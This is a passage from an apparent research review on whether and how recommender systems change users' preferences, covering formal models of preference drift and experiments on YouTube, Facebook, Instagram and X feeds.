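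The experiment was short, and participants reacted to songs instead of choosing them from a slate, so it is hard to say how much steering affects picks on a real service. If steering does affect them, experiments that compare policies are harder to interpret. If users randomly assigned to a new recommender give more likes, they may prefer what it recommends, or they may be working harder to correct it. Users who realise that a baseline policy recommends at random have no reason to steer it, so they could behave differently from other users even if the service has changed nobody's preferences.

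### Impulses and considered preferences

People also do things they would rather not do. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a recommender to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of crisps and refills it. The guest may love crisps, or may be hoping someone will take the bowl away.

In their model, a user has an impulsive side and a considered side. The considered side gets an average value v from each item while it is still interested, and after each item it stays interested with probability q. Every item also costs it 1 in time that it could have spent elsewhere. The impulsive side wants another item with probability p, and when it does, the user carries on without thinking. A session therefore continues after the considered side has had enough, until the impulsive side lets go. On average,

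session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

utility = (v − 1)/(1 − q) − p/(1 − p)

where utility is what the session is worth to the considered side. If this would be negative, the user stays away.

Suppose that v = 3, q = 0.8 and p = 0. Mara watches 5 items per session on average, for a utility of 10. A change to the service then raises her average to 8. If the new items hold her interest for longer (q = 0.875), her utility rises to 16. If they are only harder to stop watching (p = 0.75), it falls to 7. If the service makes items even harder to stop watching, her sessions get longer until they average 15 items and are worth nothing to her. Beyond that point she quits, even though her engagement had seemed to be improving.

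The whole distribution of session lengths would separate these two explanations, since 12.5% of sessions would end after one item in the first case and only 5% in the second. But we can't always tell from it which value is p and which is q, because swapping them leaves the probability of every session length unchanged. Sessions with q = 0.8 and p = 0.75 therefore have the same distribution of lengths as sessions with q = 0.75 and p = 0.8, although Mara's utility is 7 when q = 0.8 and 4 when q = 0.75. If she visits, the value v doesn't affect session length.

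Kleinberg and colleagues treat the considered side's preferences as the person's actual preferences, which is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense. Someone who thought the impulsive side's preferences were also the person's own would interpret the same sessions differently. The model also assumes that users can accurately predict how much they will get out of a visit, and that past viewing does not change them.

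### What return visits add

In this model, the considered side decides whether to open the service, so visits contain information that sessions do not. Suppose that starting a session takes Mara some effort, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 10 on a given evening, and that she visits when the session is worth more to her than the effort. She would then visit on 70% of evenings if a session is worth 7 to her and on 40% if it is worth 4, even though session lengths have the same distribution in both cases.

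In *System-2 Recommenders*, which *Recommendation and Temptation* (2024) cites, Agarwal, Usunier, Lazaric and Nickel (2024) make the more general claim that return visits can identify utility where clicks cannot. They use temporal point processes, which are statistical models of when events happen.

Any such argument must assume something about why people come back to an app, because they can open it on impulse. One option is to assume that the pull of an impulse fades within days, while a worthwhile session raises the chance of another visit for months. Visits several weeks later would then mostly reflect utility. If both effects faded at the same speed, the timing of visits would reveal only their sum. And if an impulse grew into a lasting habit, the method would count the habit as utility.

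People's circumstances also have to stay the same, or the analyst has to account for how they change. Mara may visit less because she has exams, because a rival service has the new season of her favourite series, or because she needs a rest. In *Learning to Suggest Breaks* (2022), a user interacts more often when the utility of what she consumes is above a certain level and less often when it is below, but extended use also reduces her interest. Both utility and interest are hidden, so a drop in visits could mean that the recommendations have become worse or that she has been using the service too much.

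Return visits could help show whether Mara has come to enjoy the whole service more, which her picks could not show in the third section, but they are less informative about genres. If she visits more often after months of crime dramas, she may like the crime dramas, or she may be coming back for the comedies she watches afterwards. To find out, the service could randomly vary how many crime dramas it shows her on each visit and measure how soon she returns.

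## How well can a learned user model predict preference change under a new policy?

An analyst who assumes a choice rule can try to learn the rest of the user model from the log. Carroll and colleagues (2022) train a neural network to infer how users' preferences change, then use it before deployment to forecast how a new recommender would change them.

### From logged choices to a forecast

The network is a transformer, the architecture behind most language models. It reads the slates a user has seen and the picks she made, and outputs probabilities for her next preference state. The log contains no preference states to train on, so the choice rule converts this output into a prediction about picks:

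P(next pick | next slate, history) = Σ P(next pick | u, next slate) × P(u | history)

where the sum runs over the possible preference states u. Suppose the network gives a 70% chance that Mara's gap between crime and comedy is +1 and a 30% chance that it is −1. With β = 1 and one title of each genre, she picks crime 73% of the time in the first case and 27% in the second, so the prediction is 0.7 × 0.73 + 0.3 × 0.27, or 59%. Training adjusts the network until the picks that users actually made become as probable as possible.

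To forecast the effects of a new policy, the analyst draws a slate from that policy, uses the network and the choice rule to simulate Mara's pick, and adds both to her history. The network then predicts her next preference state from the longer history, and the process repeats. The forecast is the average of many simulated futures.

This predicts what would happen to Mara from now on, but the current service may already have changed her. To estimate how she would have developed under another policy from the start, Carroll and colleagues train one network to infer her initial preferences from her later picks, and another to simulate her from that starting point. This is harder than predicting her future, because the method infers her initial preferences but not the rest of her initial internal state, such as what she expected from the service.

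### Random recommendations as a baseline

Carroll and colleagues use "natural preference shifts" to mean the changes that would occur under random recommendations. Ideally, they would like to know how preferences would develop if a person could see and consider all the available content instead of a small, biased slate. Nobody can collect that data, so they use random slates, which at least prevent the policy from steering preferences.

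A random slate still exposes Mara to content, though. If 70% of the catalogue is crime, a random recommender fills about 70% of her screen with it. Without any service, she might read her sister's novels or watch nothing.

A policy's score is the total value of users' picks according to three sets of preferences: those users have at the time, those they started with, and those they would have had under random recommendations. The first term is engagement. The other two are low if the policy has led people to pick things they would not otherwise have liked. A penalised policy is trained to maximise the sum of all three terms, weighted equally.

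### What the simulation found

In the simulation, tastes and titles are directions on a circle, and a title's value is the cosine of the angle between it and the user's taste. Users start near 130°. They choose more consistently when their tastes are near 80°, and most consistently near 270°. Consistent choosers generate more engagement, so a recommender can increase engagement by shifting users' tastes toward 270°. Users also expect the next slate to exaggerate the current one. After a slate with 60% of one type of content and 40% of another, they expect 77% and 23%.

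The log contains 10,000 trajectories of 10 steps each, 7,500 of them for training. In half of the trajectories, the recommender at each step showed a randomly chosen slate dominated by one type of content. In the other half, it showed an even mix of all content types 80% of the time and one of the slates dominated by a single type otherwise.

On the held-out trajectories, the network predicted preferences about as well as exact inference, which is the best possible method because it uses the true transition law. The network also closely reproduced the average drift of 1,000 simulated users under purely random recommendations, a policy that did not appear in the log.

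These conditions were favourable for prediction. As described, the logged slates were random and did not react to users' picks, so the log was closer to an experiment than to the records of a working recommender. The random policy was also deliberately similar to the policies in the log, unlike a policy that pushes people in one direction. The chance that ten randomly chosen dominated slates all centre on one given quarter of the circle is about one in a million, so the network probably never saw ten steps of pressure in the same direction.

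A recommender trained with reinforcement learning to maximise its total score over many steps produced this kind of pressure. Without a penalty, it concentrated users' tastes in one region, away from where random recommendations would have taken them. A myopic recommender, which considered only the next pick, had a similar but weaker effect. The table gives the scores for reinforcement learning.

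| Policy and scoring | Engagement | Value under initial preferences | Value under natural preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on true users, no penalty, true score | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Trained on true users, penalised, true score | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |
| Trained on learned model, no penalty, true score | 6.40 | −1.24 | −1.83 | 3.36 |
| The same policy, learned model's estimate | 6.49 | −0.80 | 1.48 | 7.17 |
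| Trained on learned model, penalised, true score | 5.48 | 5.61 | 4.43 | 15.52 |
| The same policy, learned model's estimate | 5.78 | 4.94 | 4.41 | 15.15 |

(The sums are as published, and some differ from the total of their parts by up to 0.03. "True users" are the simulated users, whose preferences the researchers know.)

The penalised policy scores much higher on the sum, but it was trained to maximise that sum, so the result shows that the training worked, not that the sum measures the right thing. Carroll and colleagues call the loss of engagement slight, but it is about 30%.

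The learned model ranks the policies correctly, which is enough for a designer who only wants to know whether the penalty helped. But for the unpenalised policy trained on the learned model, it estimates a sum of 7.17 when the true value is 3.36. Almost all of this error comes from the estimate of value under natural preferences, which is off by 3.31 and has the wrong sign. The estimate of engagement is off by only 0.09. The model therefore predicts engagement well but fails on the comparison with the baseline, which is the part that concerns induced change. For the penalised policy, which keeps users closer to the baseline, the estimate of value under natural preferences is almost exactly right.

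### What held-out choices can check

Researchers could not calculate this error for real people, because they would not have the true scores. They could only check how well the model predicts picks it was not trained on.

That check cannot distinguish observationally equivalent models. For example, the drifting-taste and promotion models of genres A and B would get the same score on any held-out data from that service, although they imply different induced changes.

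The network's output is ambiguous in a similar way. It predicted that Mara would pick crime 59% of the time because it assigned some probability to a gap of +1 and some to a gap of −1. A network that assigned all its probability to a gap of 0.37 would make the same prediction for that slate. More varied slates can help distinguish the two cases, which imply different choice probabilities when the difference between the titles is larger or smaller. In the simulation, every user saw varied slates.

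Carroll and colleagues also tested the effect of assuming the wrong choice rule. They kept the logit form but gave the network the wrong β for different tastes. Its predictions stayed close to those of exact inference, but larger errors in β made them worse. The loss on held-out picks rose with the error, so they suggest using that loss to compare candidate choice rules.

Checking the held-out loss works for mistakes that affect the predicted picks. In the simulation, all preference vectors have the same length, so the network can't compensate for a β that is too low by inferring stronger preferences. Without that restriction, it could, and the held-out loss would not change.

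The test also didn't cover a rule with the wrong form, such as one that omits the effect of Mara's tired evenings, described in the last section. A network that assumes the conditional logit with β = 1 can fit the rise in her crime share only by moving her gap from −0.69 to +0.69. As long as crime stays on top, it predicts her picks as well as a model that includes the tiredness. If the service then put comedy on top, the network would still predict a crime share of 67%, while the true share would be 17%.

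Carroll and colleagues consider it almost necessary to know the choice rule in advance. They note that the standard algorithm for learning the choice rule and the transition law together requires knowing how many dimensions the hidden state has, and they argue that it would not suit the nonlinear changes they expect in real users. They mention that one could instead predict only behaviour and define unwanted shifts in those terms, which would mean giving up on recovering preferences.

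### Tests against real users

Later researchers have compared simulated users with real ones, mostly using language models as the simulators. For *UserArena*, Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026) collected 64,729 shopping sessions from 11,010 people on a large Asian e-commerce platform. They then simulated a change of recommendation policy that the platform had tested in a controlled experiment. Their own simulator came closer to reproducing the real effect than the others they compared.

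*AlignUSER* (2026) ranks 55 past experiments on a food recommendation platform by the number of pages visited, and checks whether simulated users produce a similar ranking to real users. The rankings can match even if every predicted effect is much too large or too small.

Even real experiments are an imperfect standard. *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments* (2025) points out that a policy tested on a small share of users learns from data generated mostly by the old policy, so its effect in the test can differ from its effect after a full launch.

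One study, *SimUSER* (2025), looks at simulated preferences. A language model simulated 50 users who saw only action and horror films and then rated 500 randomly chosen films. They tended to give higher ratings to the genres they had seen most, especially after more than 20 pages of recommendations. The paper presents this as a reproduction of a known psychological effect and calls for further validation. The result is evidence about how the language model simulates people, and the model may reproduce the effect only because its training data described it.

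None of these tests compares a predicted change in preferences with a change measured in real people. A simulator could correctly predict every click in the shopping experiment and still be wrong about whether the new policy changed what shoppers like.

### Assuming that people move towards what they like

Instead of learning the transition law with a flexible network, researchers can assume an equation for it. Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, use a model of biased assimilation, in which people move towards content they like and away from content they dislike. Mara's preference p and each title q are lists of numbers with length 1, and her rating of a title is p·q. After she watches the title, her preference changes in two steps:

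p̃ = p + η (p·q) q

new p = p̃ / (length of p̃)

The number η sets how easily she is influenced. Suppose the first number in each list stands for crime and the second for comedy. Let p = (0.5, 0.866), q = (1, 0) and η = 0.5, so her rating of this crime drama is 0.5. The first step gives p̃ = (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5, 0.866) = (0.75, 0.866), which has length 1.146. Dividing by that length gives (0.65, 0.76), so her rating rises to 0.65. If her rating had started at −0.5, it would have fallen to −0.65.

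Each further viewing divides the tangent of the angle between p and q by 1 + η, and after five viewings her rating is 0.97. (This rate is misprinted in the published proposition but correct in the proof.) To get high ratings in this model, the service therefore only has to find any title that Mara likes slightly and keep showing it.

Dean and Morgenstern consider how to keep a user's preferences roughly where they started. Repeatedly showing her the available title closest to her preferences fails, because it pulls them towards that title. Showing a suitable random mix of titles can work if the catalogue is rich enough, because the titles' pulls then balance at her original preferences.

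The service has to know that original taste, but her ratings keep changing as it collects them. Dean and Morgenstern prove that noiseless ratings determine her initial preference locally if the titles shown span all the dimensions of taste. This means that no other preference close to it gives the same ratings. The proof uses the update rule and the value of η to undo the effect of each viewing.

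The prediction therefore depends heavily on the assumed equation. If η were unknown, the analyst could calculate it from two ratings of one title. For example, a rise from 0.5 to 0.65 implies an η of about 0.5. The analyst could then predict Mara's preferences under any policy. But the model leaves out changes that happen without recommendations, so the analyst would attribute the whole rise to the viewing, even if the sister's novels caused it. Dean and Morgenstern list such changes, and behaviour that departs from true preferences, as extensions for future work.

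Random recommendations can also change preferences in this model, so they are not a neutral baseline. Suppose Mara already leans towards crime, and the service recommends at random from a catalogue that is 70% crime and 30% comedy. Dean and Morgenstern show that if her sensitivity declines over time in a suitable way, her taste will very probably converge to pure crime. A recommender that moved her taste to pure crime just as quickly would count as inducing no change when measured against natural preference shifts.

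### Learning the strength of an exposure

Sattar, Jedra and Dean (2024), in *Learning Linear Dynamics from Bilinear Observations*, assume only that the transition law is linear and estimate its coefficients. With u_t for the preference state, s_t for the features of the exposure and y_t for the rating, their model is

u_{t+1} = A u_t + B s_t + noise

y_t = s_t · (C u_t) + noise

The matrix A describes how preferences carry over from one step to the next, and B describes what an exposure adds to them. The rating is called bilinear because it multiplies the exposure by the preference. Each exposure therefore both measures the preference and changes it.

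If there is only one feature, all three matrices are single numbers, and substituting the first equation into the second gives

y_t = s_t × (cb s_{t−1} + cab s_{t−2} + ca²b s_{t−3} + …) + noise

An analyst can regress ratings on the products of the current exposure and each earlier one. If a = 0.9, b = 0.2 and c = 1, the coefficients are 0.2, 0.18, 0.162 and so on. The ratio of successive coefficients gives a, but b and c appear only as a product, so doubling b and halving c would fit equally well. With more features, the matrices are identifiable up to a change of basis. That is enough to predict ratings under any sequence of exposures, including a baseline, but the size of the change in preferences depends on the units chosen.

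If the exposures are random, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the length of a single history, so halving the error takes a history four times as long. The number of coefficients is the number of past exposures included times the square of the number of features, so 10 past exposures and 20 features require 4,000 coefficients. Few subscribers rate that many titles, and pooling their ratings requires assuming that the same matrices apply to all of them. The experiments used synthetic data with three features. With 30 past exposures, there were 270 coefficients, and the error peaked at 300 steps, when the number of usable ratings equaled the number of coefficients.

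Sattar and colleagues also prove an error bound for exposures that are not random, provided they vary enough, and describe it as valid regardless of the policy that collected the data. However, the proof takes the exposures as given and treats the noise as independent of them. A recommender that responds to ratings breaks this condition, because a chance increase in Mara's liking for crime leads it to show her more crime.

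The model rules out some kinds of change in advance. The effects of an exposure must fade over time, so promotion can't give anyone a permanent taste. The noise must average zero, which excludes a steady independent trend such as the 0.02 a week in the first section. The effect of an exposure also can't depend on whether the person likes it, so the model excludes the central idea of biased assimilation.

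### When the system's output changes too

A third equation comes from work on generative models that train on their own output. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes a setup in which a model produces several candidates, a user picks one using a logit rule, and the model trains on the picks. The user's preference then moves a fixed fraction of the way towards the average features of the model's new output.

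For example, suppose a model writes crime stories 60% of the time and comedies 40%, and offers two stories at a time to a user whose preference weight for each genre is 0.5. Her picks leave the model's output at 60% crime. If her preference moves a tenth of the way towards that output, the weights become 0.51 for crime and 0.49 for comedy. In the next round, she slightly favours crime when the two stories differ in genre, which raises the model's crime share to 60.2%. This pulls her preference further towards crime, and the cycle repeats.

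Wei and colleagues prove that when the model trains only on users' picks, it can end up producing a single item, with users' preferences matching it. Any item with distinctive features can become that item if it starts with a large enough lead. Mixing enough fixed reference data into each round of training prevents this and leads to the same final state from every starting point. They cite experiments in which biased writing assistants shifted users' opinions, but they assume the equation for preference drift rather than estimating it from data.

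### Laws that agree on fans and disagree on everyone else

All three equations can fit the same rise in liking. The table shows how a rating changes when someone sees a crime drama, under each equation and a simple independent trend. The settings are chosen so that a first viewing raises a mild fan's rating from 0.50 to 0.65.

| Assumed law | Fan after one viewing | Fan after two | Starts at −0.50, after one viewing |
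|---|---|---|---|
| Biased assimilation, η = 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.79 | −0.65 |
| Linear, a = 0.9 and b = 0.2 | 0.65 | 0.79 | −0.25 |
| Moves 30% of the way to what is shown | 0.65 | 0.76 | −0.05 |
| Independent trend of 0.15 per step | 0.65 | 0.80 | −0.35 |

Among fans, the laws are hard to tell apart even after two viewings, especially with noisy ratings. Among people who dislike crime dramas, biased assimilation predicts that a viewing will make them dislike the genre more, while the other laws predict that they will dislike it less. A recommender mostly shows crime dramas to people who like them, so its log contains plenty of data for the first two columns and little for the last. If the service considered promoting crime dramas to everyone, its forecast for people who dislike them would come mainly from the assumed equation.

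Psychology offers some guidance, but no single law. *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (2022) discusses the mere-exposure effect, in which people come to like things more the more often they see them. In one advertising study it describes, each additional exposure raised liking by 0.2 points on a 7-point scale, but by only 0.03 points when the exposure drew attention to how unfamiliar the product was. The paper also discusses hedonic adaptation, in which people's reactions return towards their usual level. Dean and Morgenstern cite evidence that people quickly get bored with very similar recommendations. If so, even a crime drama fan's ratings could fall after another crime drama.

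## Which experiments separate the explanations, and what have they found?

A service can learn how people who dislike crime dramas respond to one by showing one to a random half of them, which would supply the data its log lacks. But whether researchers can infer anything about tastes from the result depends on what they measure afterwards and what each group saw in the meantime.

### Five designs

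| Design | What researchers do | What it can rule out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random assignment of exposure | Decide by lottery who sees more crime dramas | Independent change as the reason the groups differ | Learning, a changed taste, a changed choice rule, a changed supply |
| Holdout group | Switch the recommender off for a random group | Views that would have happened anyway | The same four, now for the policy as a whole |
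| Withdrawal after exposure | Stop the promotion and measure again later | Passing effects, such as a mood | Learning, a lasting change of taste, a supply that stays changed |
| Information without exposure | Tell some people about titles without showing them | That information as the whole explanation, if exposure adds more | Whatever people can learn only by watching |
| Common test menu | Offer every group the same options at the end | Differences in supply at the time of the test | Learning, a changed taste, a changed choice rule |

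Random assignment is the main way to separate the effect of exposure from independent changes in preference. If a lottery decides who sees more crime dramas, sisters with detective novels are equally common in both groups on average, so independent change affects both groups alike. The randomised slots discussed earlier randomise one exposure at a time.

A holdout group, which gets no recommendations, extends the lottery to the whole policy. *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data* (2015) shows why one is needed, using the example of people who visit Amazon to buy winter gloves and click on a recommended hat. Estimates based on such clicks attribute roughly 10–30% of a site's activity and revenue to recommenders, but some of those people would have searched for a hat anyway. Suppose 200 of 1,000 glove buyers reach the hat through the recommendation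 and none reach it any other way, while 150 of 1,000 buyers in a holdout group find it by themselves. The recommender then caused 50 additional views, a quarter of the click count. If the service keeps the holdout going for months and measures both groups' preferences at the end, the same subtraction gives the induced change relative to a baseline policy of no recommender.

The MovieLens experiment used one of these designs, information without exposure, to separate drawing attention to a film from recommending it. A service could combine all five designs by randomly assigning subscribers to promotion, information or neither, keeping a holdout group, returning everyone to the same screens after three months, and testing them all on one menu a month later. None of the studies below combines all five.

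### Why everyone needs the same menu

Suppose a random half of subscribers see screens with one crime drama and one comedy, while the other half see three crime dramas and one comedy. After three months, the first half pick crime 50% of the time and the second half 75%. Under the conditional logit, people who are indifferent between the genres would choose at these same rates, so the whole difference could come from supply.

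The promoted half would also pick crime 75% of the time if they had gone back to screens with one title of each genre and had acquired a gap of 1.1 in favour of crime. The crime share is the same in both cases, but tastes have changed only in the second. Showing all subscribers a screen with one title of each genre would distinguish the cases, because indifferent subscribers would go back to picking crime 50% of the time and those with an acquired taste would stay at 75%.

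The researchers have to choose the menu, because a service that picks it using past behaviour will give each group a different one. They should also test as many people who have stopped using the service as they can, since subscribers who hated the promotion may have left. If the promotion has led people to click on whatever is on top, shuffling the titles stops that habit from favouring either genre, although the habit can still make a difference in taste look smaller.

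Giving both groups the same menu can separate learning from a change of taste only if the menu offers crime dramas that both already know well. The survey proposed earlier asked about familiar films for the same reason.

### What persistence shows

Suppose the promotion ends in June and Mara still picks more crime dramas than the control group in September. Induced change and learning could both explain this. The service may have changed her taste for good, or the promotion may only have taught her that she enjoys Scandinavian crime series, which she would still know in September.

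A fading effect doesn't separate the explanations either. Under the linear law of the last section, if 90% of a preference carries over each week, an acquired taste shrinks to 66% of its original size after four weeks and 28% after twelve. The effect of learning can also fade, because people forget which series they liked or those series leave the catalogue.

Withdrawal mainly rules out explanations that nobody would call a preference, such as a good mood or a prominent position on the screen. It can do this only if it restores the old supply. If Mara saved twenty crime dramas to her watchlist during the promotion, they stay there after the promotion ends, so the old supply isn't restored.

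### An average effect and one person's change

Randomisation identifies the average effect, but many different sets of individual effects can produce the same average. Suppose 50% of the control group pick crime over comedy from the common menu, and 60% of the promoted group do. The promotion may have switched 10% of the group from comedy to crime and affected nobody else. It could also have switched all of the 50% who would have picked comedy to crime, and another 40% of the group from crime to comedy. Either way 60% pick crime, but the promotion changed 10% of people's picks in the first case and 90% in the second.

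So if Mara is in the promoted group and picks crime, the chance that she would have picked comedy without the promotion is between 1/6 and 5/6. A larger sample doesn't narrow this range, because nobody sees the same person's pick under both conditions. Researchers can narrow it by assuming, for example, that promotion never discourages anyone from picking what is promoted, but that assumption holds under only some of the laws of preference change compared in the last section.

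### The same comics in two orders

*A Field Test of Bandit Algorithms for Recommendations* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) tested whether preferences stay fixed while a system makes recommendations, as standard bandit algorithms assume. These algorithms learn which option is best by trying the options. Online workers read 50 comics, ten from each of five series, and rated their enjoyment of each comic from 1 to 9. Forty were randomly assigned to read the series in rotation, and another 38 read all ten comics of one series before starting the next. Everybody read the same comics in under half an hour, so only the order differed between the groups.

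If enjoyment of a series did not depend on when people read it or what they had read before, its average rating would be about the same in both groups. Three of the five series got significantly higher ratings in rotation. The largest difference was 0.57 points (95% interval 0.30 to 0.84), for a series of liberal political cartoons. The intervals come from resampling individual ratings, but one person's ten ratings of a series tend to be similar, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

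Random assignment rules out independent change as the cause of the difference, but almost every other explanation remains possible. Readers may have tired of a series after several in a row, or learned what kind of joke to expect. In the grouped order, they also read all of the last series at the end of the session, when they may have been bored with the whole task. Liu and colleagues mention satiation and acquired taste as possibilities but don't identify the cause. Their result is stronger evidence against a fixed rating for each series than against a fixed taste, because a reader can have a stable liking for variety.

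Averaging across all readers can also hide opposite effects of order. The office comic's average rating differed by only 0.05 between the two orders, but people who read comics less than daily rated it 0.55 higher in rotation, and daily readers rated it 0.65 lower.

That reversal needs a second test, though. It appears in all five series, but each order had only 16 or 17 daily readers. If a few of those in the grouped order were generous raters, they would have raised the ratings for every series.

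### Displayed ratings as anchors

Recommenders often show a predicted rating next to a title. Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2013), in *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?*, ran three laboratory experiments on how this number affects people's own ratings. In two, people rated television programmes immediately after watching them. Their ratings moved towards the displayed number, in proportion to how far the researchers had shifted it. The effect also depended on how reliable people thought the recommender was, so they weren't simply repeating the last number they had seen.

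Independent change can't explain this. Learning about the programme is a poor explanation too, because the researchers had distorted the number and the viewers had just seen the programme. The remaining possibilities are that seeing a high prediction made people enjoy the programme more, or that it changed their answer without changing how much they enjoyed it. The second would be a change in the rule that turns a preference into a response.

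*Recommender systems, ground truth, and preference pollution* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2022) calls the effect "preference pollution" and defines it as an effect on stated preferences, a definition that covers both possibilities. Either way, the distorted rating goes into the log and makes the prediction look more accurate than it was.

Varying how recommendations are displayed helps somewhat in choosing between the two explanations, because a display without numbers should remove the effect if people only copied numbers. *Reducing Recommender System Biases* (2019), by the same team, compared seven displays. The average shift in people's ratings differed by 0.80 between inflated and deflated recommendations when the display was a precise number, and by 0.45 when it had only two values. The format therefore accounts for some of the effect, but none of the seven displays removed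 it.

The team also ran an experiment with songs, summarised by the University of Minnesota's Carlson School, in which each extra star displayed raised what people would pay by 10–15%. Buyers are less likely to have just copied a number here, though they may have taken the stars as information about the song. None of these results shows that anyone's taste had changed a week later.

### Bots that replay a person's history

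Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, asked how much of people's partisan viewing comes from YouTube's recommendations. They chose 125 real viewing histories from a panel of US desktop users, including many from heavy viewers of far-right channels, who are rare in the panel.

For each history, four automated accounts watched the person's first 60 videos in order, so that YouTube had the same evidence about all four. One account then watched the person's next 60 videos. The other three took their next 60 from YouTube's recommendations. One always accepted the top suggestion in the sidebar, one chose randomly from the sidebar, and one chose randomly from the homepage.

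On average, the accounts that followed recommendations watched less partisan videos than the account that followed the person's own choices. The gap was small for people who mostly watched centrist channels and larger for people with more partisan viewing histories. This counts against the claim that the recommender was pushing these viewers towards more extreme videos than they would otherwise have chosen.

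Hosseinmardi and colleagues call the gap between person and bot the person's "preference". It is a good measure of what the recommender was not supplying at that time, but the experiment does not show where the preference came from. Suppose recommendations had turned one viewer into a fan of far-right channels in 2018, and another had arrived with those tastes. If their recent histories were the same, their bots would behave the same way. The design rules out current supply as the reason for the extra partisanship, but it does not rule out earlier induced change, independent change or learning. Because a bot has no taste to change, no version of the experiment could measure the effect of the next 60 videos on a person.

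The bots can measure revelation on the service's side, meaning how quickly its recommendations adjust to what an account watches. When an account with a far-right history switched to moderate videos, far-right suggestions nearly disappeared from the sidebar within about 30 videos but lasted longer on the homepage. So for a while after a person's tastes change, some of her recommendations still reflect the old ones.

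### Switching feeds off and on

Several experiments have measured people's attitudes as well as their clicks. In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior in an Election Campaign?*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) replaced the algorithmic feeds of consenting Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones during the 2020 US election. According to the published summary, these users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political and more untrustworthy content. Their political attitudes and polarisation did not detectably change.

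In related experiments with Meta, researchers showed people less reshared content or less content from like-minded sources, and political attitudes again did not change, according to *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*, a Niskanen Center interview with Guess. Garcia (2023) concluded in *Influence of Facebook algorithms on political polarization tested* that the results show the limits of trying to depolarise people by changing their feeds.

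All of these experiments took something away from people who already had it. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, also tested the effect of giving people something they had not been using. In the summer of 2023, X let users choose between a chronological and an algorithmic feed. The researchers recruited US users of both feeds, paid them to use a randomly assigned one for about seven weeks, and surveyed 4,965 of them at the end.

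Switching the algorithm on shifted people's political views, but switching it off had no detectable effect on them. Among the 1,206 people who started on the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithm ended up with more conservative views on policy and current events, by 0.12 standard deviations (95% interval 0.04 to 0.21). That is enough to move someone from the median to about the 55th percentile. Among the 3,759 who started on the algorithmic feed, switching it off moved the same measure by 0.02 in the conservative direction, which is indistinguishable from zero.

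That null result is fairly precise. The published p-value of 0.45 implies a confidence interval from about −0.03 to +0.06. If switching off undid the effect of switching on, the estimate should have been near −0.12.

Gauthier and colleagues found that people who switched to the algorithm became more likely to follow conservative accounts, especially those of activists. Because of those new follows, even their chronological feeds would have contained 9 percentage points more posts from conservative accounts. Someone who then turned the algorithm off would still see posts from many of the same accounts. Their views might persist only because of this continued exposure, as in the example of Mara's watchlist, rather than because the algorithm gave them lasting attitudes.

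The experiment also never turned the algorithm on and then off for the same people, so it doesn't test withdrawal. The two groups had chosen different feeds before it began, and people who deliberately choose a chronological feed may react differently to an algorithm. The results changed little when the groups were reweighted to match on age, education and similar characteristics, but the researchers acknowledge that unobserved traits could still contribute.

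Within each group, random assignment rules out independent change as the cause of the 0.12. The remaining explanations are that people learned, that what they value changed, and that the accounts they had newly followed changed what they were shown. To separate these, a withdrawal test would have to reset the list of followed accounts and then wait.

### Moving particular posts

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, changed a narrower part of the feed. They wrote a browser extension that reordered X while people used it, with a language model identifying posts that expressed hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic practices. After three days without changes, the extension spent a week moving these posts down some participants' feeds and moving extra ones up other participants'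 feeds. Each group had its own control group. The study ran in the summer before the 2024 US election, and 1,256 people finished it.

The day after their experiment ended, participants rated their warmth towards the other party from 0 to 100. Those who had seen fewer hostile posts were 2.1 degrees warmer than their controls (95% interval 0.2 to 4.1), and those who had seen more were 2.5 degrees colder (0.2 to 4.8). Piccardi and colleagues equate these effects with about three years of the long-term rise in partisan hostility in the US. Both intervals nearly reach zero, but effects in opposite directions from two separate experiments are more convincing than either alone.

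Surveys inside the feed found effects of about five points on anger. The follow-up survey found no significant effect on emotions, which the researchers take as a sign that the earlier effects were short-lived. But it asked how often people had felt each emotion over the past week, on a five-point scale, so some of the difference may come from how the question was asked.

An interaction log would have shown little of this, because changes in reposting, liking and time spent were not statistically significant. Behaviour may still have changed. Participants who saw more hostile posts reshared 1.07% of what they saw, about twice the 0.52% in the control group. That such a large difference was not significant suggests that the study was too small to measure resharing well.

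Independent change is excluded as an explanation here too, but learning is still possible, in the form of a changed belief. A week of hostile posts may convince someone that the other party is dangerous, and that belief would make her rate it more coldly without any change in what she cares about. "Revelation" is an odd word for this, since her belief may be wrong, but the ratings look the same.

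### How far an attitude scale measures preference

Every group answers the same survey questions, so a survey works as a kind of common menu, a big advantage over comparing clicks on different feeds. But a preference state concerns choices among options, and some attitude scales come closer to measuring such choices than others.

The ranking of policy areas in the X study comes fairly close to measuring preferences separately from beliefs. Participants ranked the same list by priority, and those who switched to the algorithmic feed were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans consider important. Other questions in the same index concern beliefs at least as much as preferences. For example, someone who comes to think that the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were contrary to the rule of law may have changed her mind about what happened, but still value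 the rule of law as much as before.

A warmth rating isn't a choice between options. The analyst needs a choice rule to translate two degrees of warmth into a vote or a choice of neighbour, and the experiment doesn't supply one. The analyst must also assume that people use the scale in the same way throughout. If a week of furious posts changes what someone counts as "cold", she may give a different number for the same feeling.

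Whether a study finds an effect depends partly on which attitudes it measures. In the X experiment, opinions on current issues changed, but partisanship and hostility between parties did not. University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* suggests that deeper political identities may take much longer to shift than a several-week experiment allows. A null result on partisanship or hostility is therefore weaker evidence of no effect than a null result on current issues.

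### Short experiments and small shares of a network

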